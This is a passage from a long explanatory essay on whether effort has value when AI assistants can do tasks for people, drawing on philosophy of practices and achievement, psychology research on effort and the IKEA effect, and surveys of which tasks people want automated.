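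Most people also don't measure an achievement by how much someone suffered for it. A first-time marathon runner may suffer more than a professional without achieving more. Zoë Johnson King, another philosopher interviewed by the Harvard Gazette, loves trying hard and thinks that effort often earns a person credit, but she denies that effort is an end in itself and calls misdirected effort a waste of resources. She sees nothing wrong with outsourcing work when only the outcome matters. With her own papers, she wants the result to be right but also cares "that I wrote it".

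That last remark is about authorship, which is different from difficulty. A poet may write four lines in ten minutes and still want them to be her own. By that test, she would miss out on writing the poem if it simply appeared, even though writing it was easy.

Difficulty probably has little or no value apart from what it contributes to an activity, a skill or a relationship. A washing machine does no serious harm by making laundry easier, and an assistant would not improve an insurance form by making it longer. Difficulty more plausibly matters when it is part of something a person has another reason to do.

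### Learning what an activity has to offer

The test assumes that people know what they would lose, but beginners often don't. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) helps to explain why. MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people gain goods that are internal to the activity, and over time they extend both their abilities and their idea of what is worth aiming for. MacIntyre counted chess and farming as practices, but not noughts and crosses or planting turnips.

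An internal good is one that people can get only by taking part in an activity. The University of Edinburgh's *Missing the point?* (2026) explains that in chess these goods include a kind of tactical awareness and strategic imagination. External goods, such as money, status and power, are attached to a practice only by circumstance, and people can get them in other ways. MacIntyre's other main example is portrait painting, whose internal goods include excellent portraits and the life of a painter, which an assistant could not provide by supplying a portrait.

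*After Virtue / Alasdair MacIntyre* (2019) reproduces a passage in which MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who would much rather have candy. The child gets 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning. The adult plays so that winning is difficult but possible for the child. As long as the child cares only about candy, cheating makes perfect sense. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually play for reasons found in chess itself, and will then gain nothing from winning by cheating.

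If asked in the first week, this child would say that nothing would be lost if the win simply appeared. A year later, the child might answer quite differently, because the effort had shaped the child's tastes as well as skill. An assistant that always supplied the winning move would satisfy the early preference but might prevent the later one from developing.

The psychiatrist Robert Waldinger describes something similar in the Harvard Gazette. His school in Iowa made him write weekly essays, and he agonised over them. At 12 he would have been thrilled to be let off, but he is now glad that his teachers made him do it, because he learned to think as well as to write. This is only one successful writer's memory, and some of his classmates may remember only the agony. Parents and teachers can also defend almost any drudgery by promising that a child will be grateful later.

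Under MacIntyre's distinction, people can care about external goods, such as pay, and still engage in a practice. *Moral education at work*, an article on his concept of a practice, argues that people who work only for pay are not engaging in one, however complex the work is. But a carpenter who needs the money may also want the joints to be good, and would then lose something if a machine made them.

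### Does automation take achievement out of work?

The Go champion Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019 because he no longer saw the point of competing when he couldn't beat the machines. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use his story to introduce their argument that automation creates "achievement gaps", where people can no longer achieve things through their work as they once did.

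Lee's retirement is an odd example, because AlphaGo did not take over his games. He could still play, but he could no longer be the best. In Nguyen's terms, he seems to have been at least partly an achievement player. Someone who goes to a Go club to think about interesting positions does not have the same reason to stop.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, describes the main argument, which comes from Danaher and Nyholm. They judge an achievement by the value of the output, how far the worker caused it, how much effort or commitment the worker put in, and whether the worker acted voluntarily. Automation can reduce all of these except voluntariness. For example, a furniture maker who now repairs the machine that makes the chairs may be busy and well paid, but she contributes less directly to each chair. Danaher and Nyholm think people lose less when they direct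 the machines than when they maintain them or follow the machines' instructions.

Scripter agrees that automation can create some gaps. He doubts that anyone has shown it will leave people with fewer achievements overall, and describes two ways in which it might add to them:

- Achievement spread occurs when automating one task helps less skilled people to achieve a larger aim. With a diagnostic tool, a rural doctor may save patients who would otherwise have died.
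- An achievement swap occurs when automation frees people for other challenging tasks. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had replaced difficult, tedious calculations and left more time for building models, which is also difficult but more enjoyable.

Scripter considers an objection to achievement spread in which a company invents a technology that lets anyone cure any illness by touch. He accepts that healing might no longer be an achievement, but replies that real doctors would still have plenty of difficult things to do. That is a good answer when a tool automates only diagnosis, but it is less reassuring if AI systems also automate most of the other tasks. Scripter acknowledges that philosophy cannot predict the balance. In medicine, though, achievement can hardly be the main concern, because no patient should stay ill just so that a doctor has something to do.

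Scripter also thinks that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe some of the harm. They mention warehouse workers whose routes an algorithm plans. Scripter points out that choosing a route was never much of an achievement and that the work is still physically hard. The workers lose control over how they work, so he calls this an autonomy gap. The label affects the remedy, because managers who thought the problem was a lack of achievement might offer competitions and awards while still monitoring every movement. A person can similarly do plenty of work with an AI assistant but make few of the decisions, for instance by pasting in one suggested change after another.

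W. Jared Parmer challenges the idea that achievement makes work meaningful. He argues in the *Journal of Ethics* that achievements are things people complete, while many of the most meaningful activities have no end. Someone who finishes a book on Kant can go on doing philosophy, and someone who nurses a patient back to health can go on caring for people. Parmer thinks the finished tasks matter because they are part of these continuing activities. If he is right, a worker may lose little by handing over a task, as long as she still helps decide what the work is for and what counts as doing it well.

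This fits many hobbies and professions better than a list of achievements does. A gardener does not stop enjoying her garden each time she finishes a flower bed. But Parmer also argues that machines cannot automate such open-ended work, because automation requires someone to define the steps. Current AI models weaken that argument, since people routinely give them loosely defined tasks and leave them to work out the steps. His point about care is stronger. If a robot that does not care about anyone takes over a nurse's duties, the patient may get the right medicine without anyone caring for them.

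### Could games take the place of work?

If machines did all the necessary work, people could still play games. Suits imagined a utopia in which they had nothing else to do, though Mitchell notes that the vision collapses almost as soon as Suits has described it. In *Work, Play, Reality*, Ober and Tasioulas doubt that games could adequately replace work for most people. They argue that a nurse, plumber or farmer achieves something worthwhile, while getting a ball into a hole is trivial. They point to well-paid office jobs that are challenging but pointless, which many people find unfulfilling. They also suspect that achievement is not the main value of most games, since factory workers who kick a ball about at lunchtime, for example, are probably just having fun.

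As Nguyen explains, the philosopher Thomas Hurka values games as difficult achievements but ranks them below activities such as science, which are difficult and also produce knowledge. Nguyen replies that this overlooks what is special about games. In ordinary life, people have to struggle with whatever problems they happen to have, while a game designer can shape the obstacles to make the struggle interesting or beautiful. The goal of a game is worth pursuing for the activity it makes possible, not for what happens after somebody wins.

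Nguyen convincingly answers the charge that games are a waste of time. But he does not show that games could replace the experience of being useful to someone, and it is hard to see how they could. For example, a nurse who took up chess might love it and still miss helping her patients.

Lederman (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, agrees that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, but does not think a world without such needs would be worse overall. He argues that most work is unpleasant, and that it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprived someone of the chance to be a hero. This seems right about the world as a whole, though the nurse may still have lost something that mattered to her.

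Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, explains why such losses can be hard to make up. People's sources of meaning depend on their histories and identities, so a person cannot always switch to another activity just because it is also worthwhile. For example, someone who has spent thirty years becoming a good translator cannot carry that history over to tennis. This is a reason to take the loss seriously, but not necessarily to preserve the job, since customers and employers also have interests in how the work gets done.

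### Effort for other people

In 2019 the journalist John Seabrook had typed "I am p" in an email to his son and was about to write "pleased" when the software suggested "proud of you". He accepted, realised that he didn't say this often enough, and felt uneasy. In *The Machine Speaks*, Hartford and Stein (2024) use the story to ask what people lose when machines speak for them.

They describe two ways effort can matter in a relationship. It can reveal care that already exists, as when someone spends an evening finding the right words for a grieving friend. It can also generate care. They imagine a husband who looks after his wife through a long illness. Looking after her may show how much he loves her and also deepen that love. Similarly, a person struggling to write a letter of condolence may feel that they are getting nowhere, when they are in fact trying to understand what their friend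 is going through.

Either of these two kinds of value can be lost without the other. If a friend never learns that an assistant wrote the letter, she may still take it as a sign of care, although she may be mistaken, but the sender has missed the evening of thinking about her. Someone might also work on a letter all evening and then send a polished version that sounds AI-generated, in which case the friend might not recognise the thought that went into it.

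Hartford and Stein's strongest claim is that making an effort for someone conveys value whatever the effort achieves. There are obvious exceptions. A man who spends all Saturday failing to fix his neighbour's tap has been kind, but she might have preferred that he recommend a plumber. People can also work hard for someone out of guilt or a wish to impress. Caring for a sick partner can leave a person exhausted and resentful as well as more loving. Effort is evidence of care only when care is the likely explanation, and it only sometimes creates care. Hartford and Stein offer a philosophical argument and call for more empirical research. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people value things more when they have worked for them.

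They also describe effort as a burden that people always want to avoid. Suits's golfers are a counterexample, and so are many people who do things for those they love. A father who reads to his daughter at bedtime may look forward to it all day.

One of their examples is the birthday greeting. They argue that remembering a friend's birthday used to mean something, but that Facebook reminders have made it increasingly meaningless, and people can now schedule a standard message without thinking of the friend at all. The scheduled message does seem worthless. But a reminder replaces only the remembering, and the person still has to decide whether to call and spend half an hour on the phone. A forgetful person may set reminders because they care about their friends.

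The same distinction applies to writing with an assistant. Someone who struggles with written English may know exactly what she wants to tell a bereaved friend, and help with grammar would remove very little of the effort that expresses her care. Hartford and Stein allow for this when they say the harms depend on how people use the technology and how passive they become. They quote a psychologist's advice that the best toys are "90% the kid, 10% the toy". It is hard to divide a letter into percentages, but the writer can ask which part of the work involved thinking about her friend.

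### What the four test cases contain

Most of the effort in the insurance claim is incidental. A small part may be formative, because reading the policy would teach the householder what it covers, but a short summary could teach them most of that. If the ruined furniture belongs to the householder's elderly father, an assistant can still fill in the form, but going through the photographs with him may be a way for the householder to keep him company after the flood.

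The wedding speech contains much more. Choosing stories about her sister is expressive effort, and it may remind the speaker of things she had forgotten. Since she has never given a speech, writing and practising this one would also be formative. Trimming the draft from seven minutes to five is probably incidental. The effort of giving the speech is constitutive, because she would not have toasted her sister if the guests merely remembered a perfect speech that she never gave.

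These distinctions help assess Sarah Roth's use of a chatbot for her toast. She came up with the idea of speaking as her sister's dog, so she had done some of the thinking. It is less clear what she lost by having the chatbot develop the idea. She lost some expressive effort if she would otherwise have spent the time remembering how her sister behaves with the dog, but much less if she would have spent it looking for a better opening joke.

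The effort in the algebra homework is mainly formative, but copying out the questions and spending an hour on a misprint are incidental. A student who gets the first fifteen exercises right may learn very little from the last five, while another may need all twenty. For the few who enjoy algebra as a puzzle, the effort is also partly constitutive. A student who hates algebra would still lose the practice if the answers appeared, even though they may say that nothing would be lost.

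The computer game shows most clearly that the same work can involve different kinds of effort for different people. Finding the bug is constitutive effort for a hobbyist who programs for the puzzle. For one who loves designing levels, it is incidental, and an assistant that fixed the bug would leave more time for design. A parent who wants their child to be able to play by Sunday may see nearly all the work as incidental, unless it matters to both of them that the parent made the game. Even the hobbyist who enjoys the puzzle may want some help after three evenings of searching. A hint about where to look could make the problem interesting again, whereas a complete fix would end the puzzle and a fourth evening without help might only be miserable.

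## Do people value effort, or only persuade themselves that they do?

A climber who says she would miss the climb may be right about what she values, or she may be defending a cold, expensive habit that she has already spent years on. Psychologists have studied both possibilities, mostly with small tasks such as assembling boxes or writing slogans. If people merely talk themselves into valuing effort, they might not miss it for long if an assistant removed it.

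### The effort paradox

People avoid effort, but they also seek it out and value what it brings. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews the evidence for both tendencies. It distinguishes effort from difficulty, which is a property of the task. For example, someone can put very little effort into a difficult exam.

Plenty of evidence indicates that effort is unpleasant. If both arms of a maze lead to the same reward, rats usually learn to avoid the more demanding one. People working hard tense the muscle used for frowning, report stress and frustration, and will often accept a smaller reward for an easier task. Yet mountaineers say they value climbing because it is so hard, and many animals will work for food even when they could get the same food without working.

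An article in Neuroscience News argues that people avoid wasted effort rather than effort itself. When two routes lead to the same reward, the extra effort of the harder one is wasted, so choosing the easier one may only show a dislike of waste. This explains the choice of an easier route through a maze well, but not why people give up part of a reward to avoid work. *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* (Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht, 2023) suggests that idleness may be at least as unpleasant as effort, because it leads to boredom. Some effort may therefore appeal to people mainly because doing nothing is boring.

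Inzlicht and colleagues describe two ways in which effort could add value, starting from a formula for how much a given amount of effort is worth to someone:

*expected value = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome) + value of the effort itself*

Effort might make the outcome more valuable. An outcome that would otherwise be worth V would be worth V + (w × E × V), where E is the amount of effort and w is how heavily the person weighs it. For example, if a working computer game would otherwise be worth 10 to a hobbyist, E is 2 and w is 0.1, the game would be worth 12. Effort would also make bad outcomes worse, so a loss of 10 would become a loss of 12.

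Effort might instead be rewarding in itself, in which case its value would be that reward minus the effort's drawbacks. The hobbyist would get the reward even if the game never worked.

Whether the hobbyist gains from help with a bug depends on which account is right. If effort only adds value to a finished game, someone who is stuck may be better off with help, but if searching for the bug is rewarding in itself, a fix also ends that reward. Inzlicht and colleagues found more research showing that effort adds value to its products than showing that people value the effort itself.

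### What people will pay for their own work

In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) tested whether people overvalue things they have made. They named the effect after IKEA because its customers usually assemble the furniture themselves. In most of their experiments, participants stated the most they would pay for an object, and the researchers then drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the object at the random price, so participants had no reason to understate what it was worth to them. For Lego sets, pairs of participants bid against each other, and the higher bidder paid their own bid.

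| Experiment | Participants | Average bids |
|---|---|---|
| Plain storage box | 52 | $0.78 from people who had assembled it; $0.48 from people who saw it ready-made |
| Origami frog or crane | 106 | $0.23 from the folders for their own; $0.05 from other people for the same origami; $0.27 from other people for experts' origami |
| Small Lego set, built | 118 across all three Lego groups | $0.84 for their own set; $0.42 for their partner's |
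| Lego set, built and then taken apart | | $0.43 for their own; $0.29 for their partner's |
| Lego set, ready-made | | $0.32 for the set they were given; $0.26 for their partner's |
| Storage box, finished or unfinished | 39 | $1.46 from people who finished it; $0.59 from people who had to stop two steps early |

The boxes and Lego sets were standard products assembled from instructions, so people couldn't tailor them to their own taste. The origami folders also seem to have misjudged other people's opinions. Another 14 students who folded cranes bid an average of 19 cents for their own and guessed that the average student would bid 21.

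The effect largely disappeared when people took apart the Lego sets they had built. These people had spent longer with the bricks than those who only built a set, so time and touch cannot explain the higher bids for finished sets. Norton and colleagues concluded that labour makes people love a product only when they complete it successfully. They suggested that success makes people feel competent, an idea they returned to in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (2012).

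The unfinished boxes are weaker evidence. Nobody in that experiment bid on a ready-made box, so it cannot show whether partial assembly added value. Some participants may also have bid less because they would have to finish the job. More generally, the samples were small and the participants were mostly students bidding a dollar or so, so the results may not apply to someone who spends a year on a computer game.

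Still, the results suggest that help could sometimes make people value their work more. A beginner who finishes a game with a few hints may value it more than one who abandons it half-built. Norton and colleagues did not test this, and nobody in their experiments had an assistant complete the last two steps.

### Meaning, pay and prose

*Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) summarises a study by Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht (2025) of how much meaning people find in their work. When the researchers made a pointless task harder, people felt that it had more purpose and meaning, but this feeling declined once the task demanded too much effort.

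People also found prose they had written more meaningful than prose ChatGPT had helped them write. They wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished text written by AI. Someone who cared only about quality would presumably have wanted more for the better text.

The equal prices have several possible explanations, however. People may have valued having written something, or they may have charged for their time. They may also have thought their writing was better than it was. *Work More, Then Feel More* (Jiga-Boy, Toma and Corneille, 2014) reports evidence of this kind of mistake. The researchers asked PhD students awaiting a journal's decision how happy they would be if their manuscript were accepted. Students who thought they had worked harder expected to be happier, largely because they believed the manuscript was better. In a second study, the researchers varied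 how much effort people put into an advertising slogan, and those who worked harder wrongly thought their slogans were better.

*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people were willing to earn less in return for AI help with writing. They also felt less ownership of a text when AI acted as the writer than when it acted as an editor. These results are compatible, because a person can regret losing authorship and still value the saved time more.

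People can also find effort meaningful without enjoying it. *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* (Campbell, Depow and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,569 participants. In one study, participants rated effortful activities as more meaningful but less enjoyable than easy ones. An assistant that asked only whether people enjoyed an activity would miss part of what they valued.

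### Can people learn to like effort?

The psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that people and animals learn to value effort when it regularly leads to rewards. He called this learned industriousness. Effort may become rewarding, or at least less unpleasant, in the same way that a dog comes to respond to a bell it always hears before dinner.

Inzlicht and colleagues describe experiments that support this theory. Rats that had to press a lever hard for a reward later persisted longer on an unrelated runway task than rats that only had to press it lightly. College students and older children rewarded for demanding mental tasks later worked harder and longer on unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy tasks. This comparison cannot show whether the hard tasks made people more industrious, the easy ones made them less so, or both.

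People may persist at work without enjoying it, so *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) looked for physical signs of pleasure in 194 people. The researchers first rewarded participants for effort on a mental task, then gave them another task without any reward. Earlier rewards for effort led to stronger activity in a muscle used for smiling after people exerted themselves on the unrewarded task. This activity is modest evidence of pleasure, but it does not depend on people's own accounts of why they worked.

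Rewards can also change how effort feels without making people work harder. In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, participants who received feedback as they completed parts of a task found their effort more rewarding, but did not report trying harder. The researchers think the feedback reminded people of earlier times when effort had paid off.

### How much can self-justification explain?

The sceptical explanation for this is effort justification, which comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, such as "I worked hard for this" and "this is not worth much". People can't undo the work, so they can reduce the discomfort by raising their opinion of the result. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills put women through a severe initiation, a mild one or none before they joined a discussion group. The women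 who had the severe initiation liked the group most.

Effort justification fits many of the findings about finished products. It could explain why people overprice their origami and overrate their slogans. It also explains why people become less attached to a task when the payment is large enough, because the money already gives them a reason for having done the work.

Self-persuasion explains the results for the dismantled Lego less well. If effort alone created value, participants who had built a set and taken it apart should have been at least as attached to it as those who had only built one. A defender could reply that they had nothing left to justify, since what they had made was gone. But then the explanation must involve more than people valuing whatever they have worked for.

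Animal studies also challenge the idea that people only persuade themselves that they value effort. Rats, pigeons, starlings and locusts place more value on food they had to work for, and locusts seem unlikely to be justifying their effort to themselves. Researchers have suggested that effort puts an animal in an unpleasant state, which makes the food seem better by contrast. This explanation does not require self-deception, but it does not imply that the effort itself is valued either. A sandwich may taste wonderful after a ten-mile walk simply because the walker is tired and hungry.

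Effort justification applies to past effort, but people sometimes value effort in advance. They donate more to a charity when the fundraising event they will take part in is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic. Liking the result of one task also doesn't easily explain why students then work harder on a different one.

Self-justification therefore probably explains some of the high prices people put on their work, but not why they sign up for a marathon. They may sign up for other doubtful reasons, such as wanting to impress their colleagues.

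### Does it matter where a value came from?

Suppose self-justification did explain why someone treasures an origami frog. He is probably wrong if he thinks a stranger would pay 23 cents for it, and the other bids are good evidence of that. But if he wants to keep it because he made it, there is no similar mistake to correct, since he did make it.

The way people came to value something can still be a reason to doubt that it is good for them. Norton and colleagues note that researchers have studied effort justification in both psychotherapy and brainwashing. If the same process can attach people to a useful treatment and to their captors' ideas, attachment alone is poor evidence of benefit. For example, a student who endured a humiliating initiation may love a club that offers little.

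One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether people would still value the thing if they understood how they came to value it. After reading about Aronson and Mills, the student might realise that the club is dull. A woman who has spent six years restoring a boat would probably still want it, because she can point to what she learned, the summers on the water and having done the work herself. This test of reflective preference is imperfect, since people can read about self-justification and carry on justifying themselves.

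Tiredness, habit and advertising also lead people to prefer convenience, so it would be unfair to apply this suspicion only to effort. Someone who dismissed every preference with a psychological explanation would have to dismiss the wish to save time as well. A preference should count if people still endorse it when they understand why they have it, and many people who garden or run seem to do so.

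### The case against frictionless AI

Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht apply this research to AI. They use "friction" to mean the difficulty people experience in pursuing a goal, which often comes with frustration and corrective feedback. They argue that a moderate amount of friction helps people learn, stay motivated and find meaning, but that people naturally take the easiest route to a goal. Since AI makes that route much easier, people who rely too heavily on AI may lose these benefits without meaning to.

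Their claim about learning depends partly on research into difficulties that improve memory and understanding. They base their claim about meaning on the experiments by Campbell and colleagues and an older study of what people consider a good life. Participants in that study said they preferred ease, but rated lives of effortful engagement as more desirable and morally better. Inzlicht also co-authored the 2018 review and the experiments on meaning, so these are not three independent lines of support.

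Zohar and colleagues also warn of a vicious cycle. If AI takes over the effort in some area of life, people get fewer of the rewards that used to motivate them there, so they rely on AI more and lose more motivation. Learned industriousness makes this plausible, but the experiments used short tasks and did not follow people over years of using an assistant.

Research on charity suggests that the problem could affect even people who never use AI. Inzlicht and colleagues report that people are less willing to join an effortful fundraiser when they can see an effortless way to raise money for the same cause, because the work then seems pointless. A hobbyist might similarly lose heart on learning that an assistant could build the whole game in an afternoon. However, an easy alternative does not always have this effect, since people still run for pleasure.

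Zohar and colleagues make a similar argument about companionship. They describe loneliness as a signal, like hunger, that prompts people to call a friend or accept an invitation. An AI companion may relieve the feeling without giving the person a friend. It makes few demands and tends to agree with its user, while friends disagree, need help at inconvenient times and sometimes point out mistakes. Zohar and colleagues do not want lonely people to suffer for the sake of their social skills, and they say it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an isolated 85-year-old widow.

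The authors think the danger depends on a person's stage of life. Older people have usually learned to persevere, cope with failure and find meaning in their work, so they can use AI to save time. Younger people who do the same may skip the experiences that teach these things. Schools still ask pupils to show their working even though calculators exist, and the authors think young people similarly need to struggle through the full process before they can benefit from shortcuts.

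This is sensible advice about formative effort, although age is only a rough guide to experience. A 60-year-old may be new to programming, and a 17-year-old may have been doing it for years. Stage of life is much less relevant to constitutive effort, since a retired engineer may program for the puzzle without caring about improving. Experience does not make expressive effort unnecessary either, because a widow's letter to an old friend may matter as much as a teenager's.

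### Washing machines and paperwork

Zohar and colleagues consider the objection that washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers also remove effort, and that hardly anyone wants banking or train travel to be more frustrating. They agree that such technologies usually do more good than harm, but give two reasons for treating AI differently. AI takes over intellectual and creative work, whereas earlier machines mainly took over physical or clerical work. It also removes far more friction. A washing machine removes tedious work that offers little learning or meaning, but a chatbot can take someone from an idea to a finished text without any serious thought.

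By these standards, they have little reason to object to an assistant that does only clerical work, such as preparing a forgotten invoice or filling in an insurance claim, even if the assistant does nearly all of it.

Whether friction does a person any good matters more than whether it is mental or physical. To illustrate the kind of experience they want to protect, Zohar and colleagues compare a hiker who struggles to a summit with people who take a chairlift. The chairlift is much older than ChatGPT and replaces physical effort, yet its passengers go without that experience. Checking a long contract for inconsistent dates is mental work, but few people would miss it.

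The inverted U cannot settle that question in advance, because it implies only that there can be too little effort or too much, not how much is best for a particular person writing a particular letter. It even supports some uses of AI, since a person overwhelmed by a task might find it more meaningful with help. AI also doesn't always remove friction to an extreme degree, and someone who asks it to criticize a draft may end up with more work than before.

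Clerical work can also involve some useful thought. While sorting a year's receipts, a freelancer may notice that her most demanding client pays the least. She might miss this if an assistant did the sorting, but the assistant could point it out in a sentence. Losses of this kind seem small and fairly easy to repair.

The reply to the washing-machine objection works for paperwork, but it does not justify a general-purpose assistant as a whole, because the same assistant that finishes an invoice will also write a condolence letter.

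## Which tasks do people want to keep for themselves?

Most tasks fall somewhere between preparing an invoice, which few people would mind leaving to an assistant, and writing a condolence letter, which many would. When researchers asked people about hundreds of individual tasks, respondents usually wanted AI to do some of the work but not all of it. They were also less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed, a pattern that appears in several studies but is modest in each.

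### Nine areas of everyday life

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which produced 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

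| Area | One of its five tasks | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Translating documents or conversations | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding or creating recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Managing subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Preparing expense claims | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Planning workouts | 1.95 |
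| Creative work | Drafting stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

Eight of the nine averages are within half a point of each other. The exception is mental health, where people wanted AI to do nothing at all in 31.8% of ratings, compared with 10.4% for travel. People also trusted AI least with mental health and worried about privacy there as much as they did with their finances, so these ratings don't necessarily mean that they valued the effort of keeping a journal.

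The high average for communication doesn't show that people would happily let AI write to their friends. Only one of the area's five tasks involves drafting messages, and its description doesn't distinguish messages to friends from messages to a landlord. The other tasks include scheduling appointments, summarising meetings and dealing with customer service.

Surprisingly, people refused AI help less often for learning than in any other area, even though much of the effort in learning is formative. One reason may be that some of the tasks, such as making flashcards, are partly preparation for learning. People may also have been imagining a tutor. One participant wanted a language system to "adapt to my level and track my progress", which is a request for help with studying rather than a way to avoid it.

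Participants who wanted at least some AI involvement also described how the AI should do the task. In about two-thirds of the 2,156 usable descriptions, they asked for help or guidance, and in nearly half they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself. A quarter of the descriptions included both requests. For appointment scheduling, people mostly wanted the AI to do the task itself, while for emotional distress 92% wanted support, such as a "sounding board".

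Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final decision. One participant wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". But only 8.8% of the descriptions included an explicit request for this kind of control. Approving work is also different from doing it. A woman who approves a finished speech for her sister's wedding controls what she says, but she hasn't spent the evening thinking about her sister.

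### How much does fulfilment matter?

The same survey asked how worried people would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could fully perform the task. More worried people wanted less automation, but the link was small. In a statistical model that held constant people's trust in the AI, the savings they expected and several other answers, each extra point of worry on a five-point scale went with 0.077 points less desire for automation. Each extra point of trust went with 0.473 points more. Other things being equal, the most and least worried people would differ by about 0.3 points in their desire for automation, while the most and least trusting would differ by about 1.9.

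A second model, designed for ranked answers, gave similar results. Each additional point of worry multiplied the odds of choosing a higher level of automation by 0.80, and each additional point of trust multiplied them by 3.03.

These figures may understate how much people value doing things themselves. Someone can enjoy planning a trip without fearing that life would be duller if AI did it, so the question would miss some people who value the task. The first model also controlled for how far people wanted AI to take the lead, which is close to how much they wanted it to do. Both models adjusted for the area of life, so their estimates for fulfilment exclude any part it plays in the differences between areas such as creative work and travel.

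A more direct measure would be how often people refused help because they enjoyed the task. In about a third of ratings, people wanted AI to do little or nothing, and they then chose their reasons from a list that included "I enjoy doing this task myself", the risk of serious mistakes, concerns about personal data and the feeling that a task was too personal. But Wheeler and colleagues do not report how often people chose each reason. People who wanted AI to do "a moderate amount" never saw the list, even though someone who enjoys only part of a task might well give that answer.

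### Which tasks would people give up at work?

Workers have given similar answers about their jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 1,500 US workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The tasks came from a US Department of Labor database and were limited to those that people can do on a computer. Workers rated only familiar tasks from their own occupation. They first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job, then rated how much they would want AI to do the task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

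The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. A 3 meant that workers "moderately" wanted AI to do the task, so they didn't necessarily want to keep the rest for themselves. Only about 6% of tasks averaged 2 or lower.

Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks where they feared losing their jobs (−0.22). A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means exactly opposite rankings. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, though employers might fill that time with similar tasks. Workers chose this reason in 69% of the cases where they rated a task at least 3, compared with 47% for repetitiveness and 26% for stress.

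Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where only 17.1% of tasks had an average above 3. One worker in this sector wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive and tedious, but added, "No content creation." Across the whole survey, workers also had reasons other than enjoyment for their reluctance. Among those who expressed concerns about using AI, 45% mentioned its unreliability, 23% losing their jobs and 16% its lack of human qualities.

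The researchers also asked how much collaboration between worker and AI each task would need. An equal partnership was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group who mostly considered human involvement essential. Shao and colleagues interpret these answers as the role workers want, but the question was about what the task needs. An editor who expects AI to make mistakes could call human involvement essential without enjoying the work.

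Workers in one study wanted more automation for tasks they considered worthless. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) drew on David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them consider worthless. They asked 202 workers how far they agreed with five statements about tasks they knew well, such as that nothing important would change if they stopped doing the task, and combined the answers into a single score, with higher scores for tasks that seemed more worthless. When the score was one standard deviation higher, workers wanted 0.39 points more automation on a five-point scale, and they thought the task needed less human involvement.

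Ratings could differ greatly within a job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but recording vital signs less meaningful. Processing loan applications and preparing legal documents seemed pointless to workers, though someone presumably needs them done. Ghia and colleagues warn that a task can feel pointless and still be useful. If a weekly report really is useless, ending it would be better than having an assistant write it.

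Their measure also works much better for jobs than for hobbies. Nothing important would change if the hobbyist stopped programming a game that no one is waiting for, but that doesn't give them a reason to want an assistant to finish it.

### Do people want to save time on housework?

Companies often advertise household technology as a way to save time. In *Why Automate This?* (2025), Ray, Fei-Fei and colleagues tested whether people want robots to do the activities that take up most of their day. They combined three sets of US data. In the first, 1,949 people rated on a ten-point scale how much they wanted a robot to do various tasks. The second recorded how long Americans spend on different activities, and the third recorded how they feel while doing them.

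People's wish to have a robot do an activity had almost no correlation with the time they spent on it (0.03). The wish was stronger for activities that made people less happy (a correlation of −0.36) and for those that caused more pain (0.30). Of all household activities, for example, cooking took the most time, but people were least interested in having a robot do it. They were much keener to hand over the cleaning up afterwards, which they enjoyed less.

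This would have pleased Borgmann, but it is an average, and some people still dread cooking the family's Sunday lunch.

Among the chores they wanted to give up, men ranked laundry and sewing higher than women did, while women ranked repairs and garden care higher. Each group was more eager to automate work that the other did more of. Ray and colleagues suggest that each may want someone or something else to do these jobs. Women also tended to want robots for activities that women found stressful, whereas stress made almost no difference to men's preferences.

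The robot survey covered different people from the other two datasets, so the respondents who wanted a robot to clean the kitchen were not the ones who reported how cleaning felt. The study can therefore show that people want robots for chores that Americans generally dislike, but not that a person's own feelings about a chore explain whether they want a robot to do it.

### Is AI better at the tasks people enjoy?

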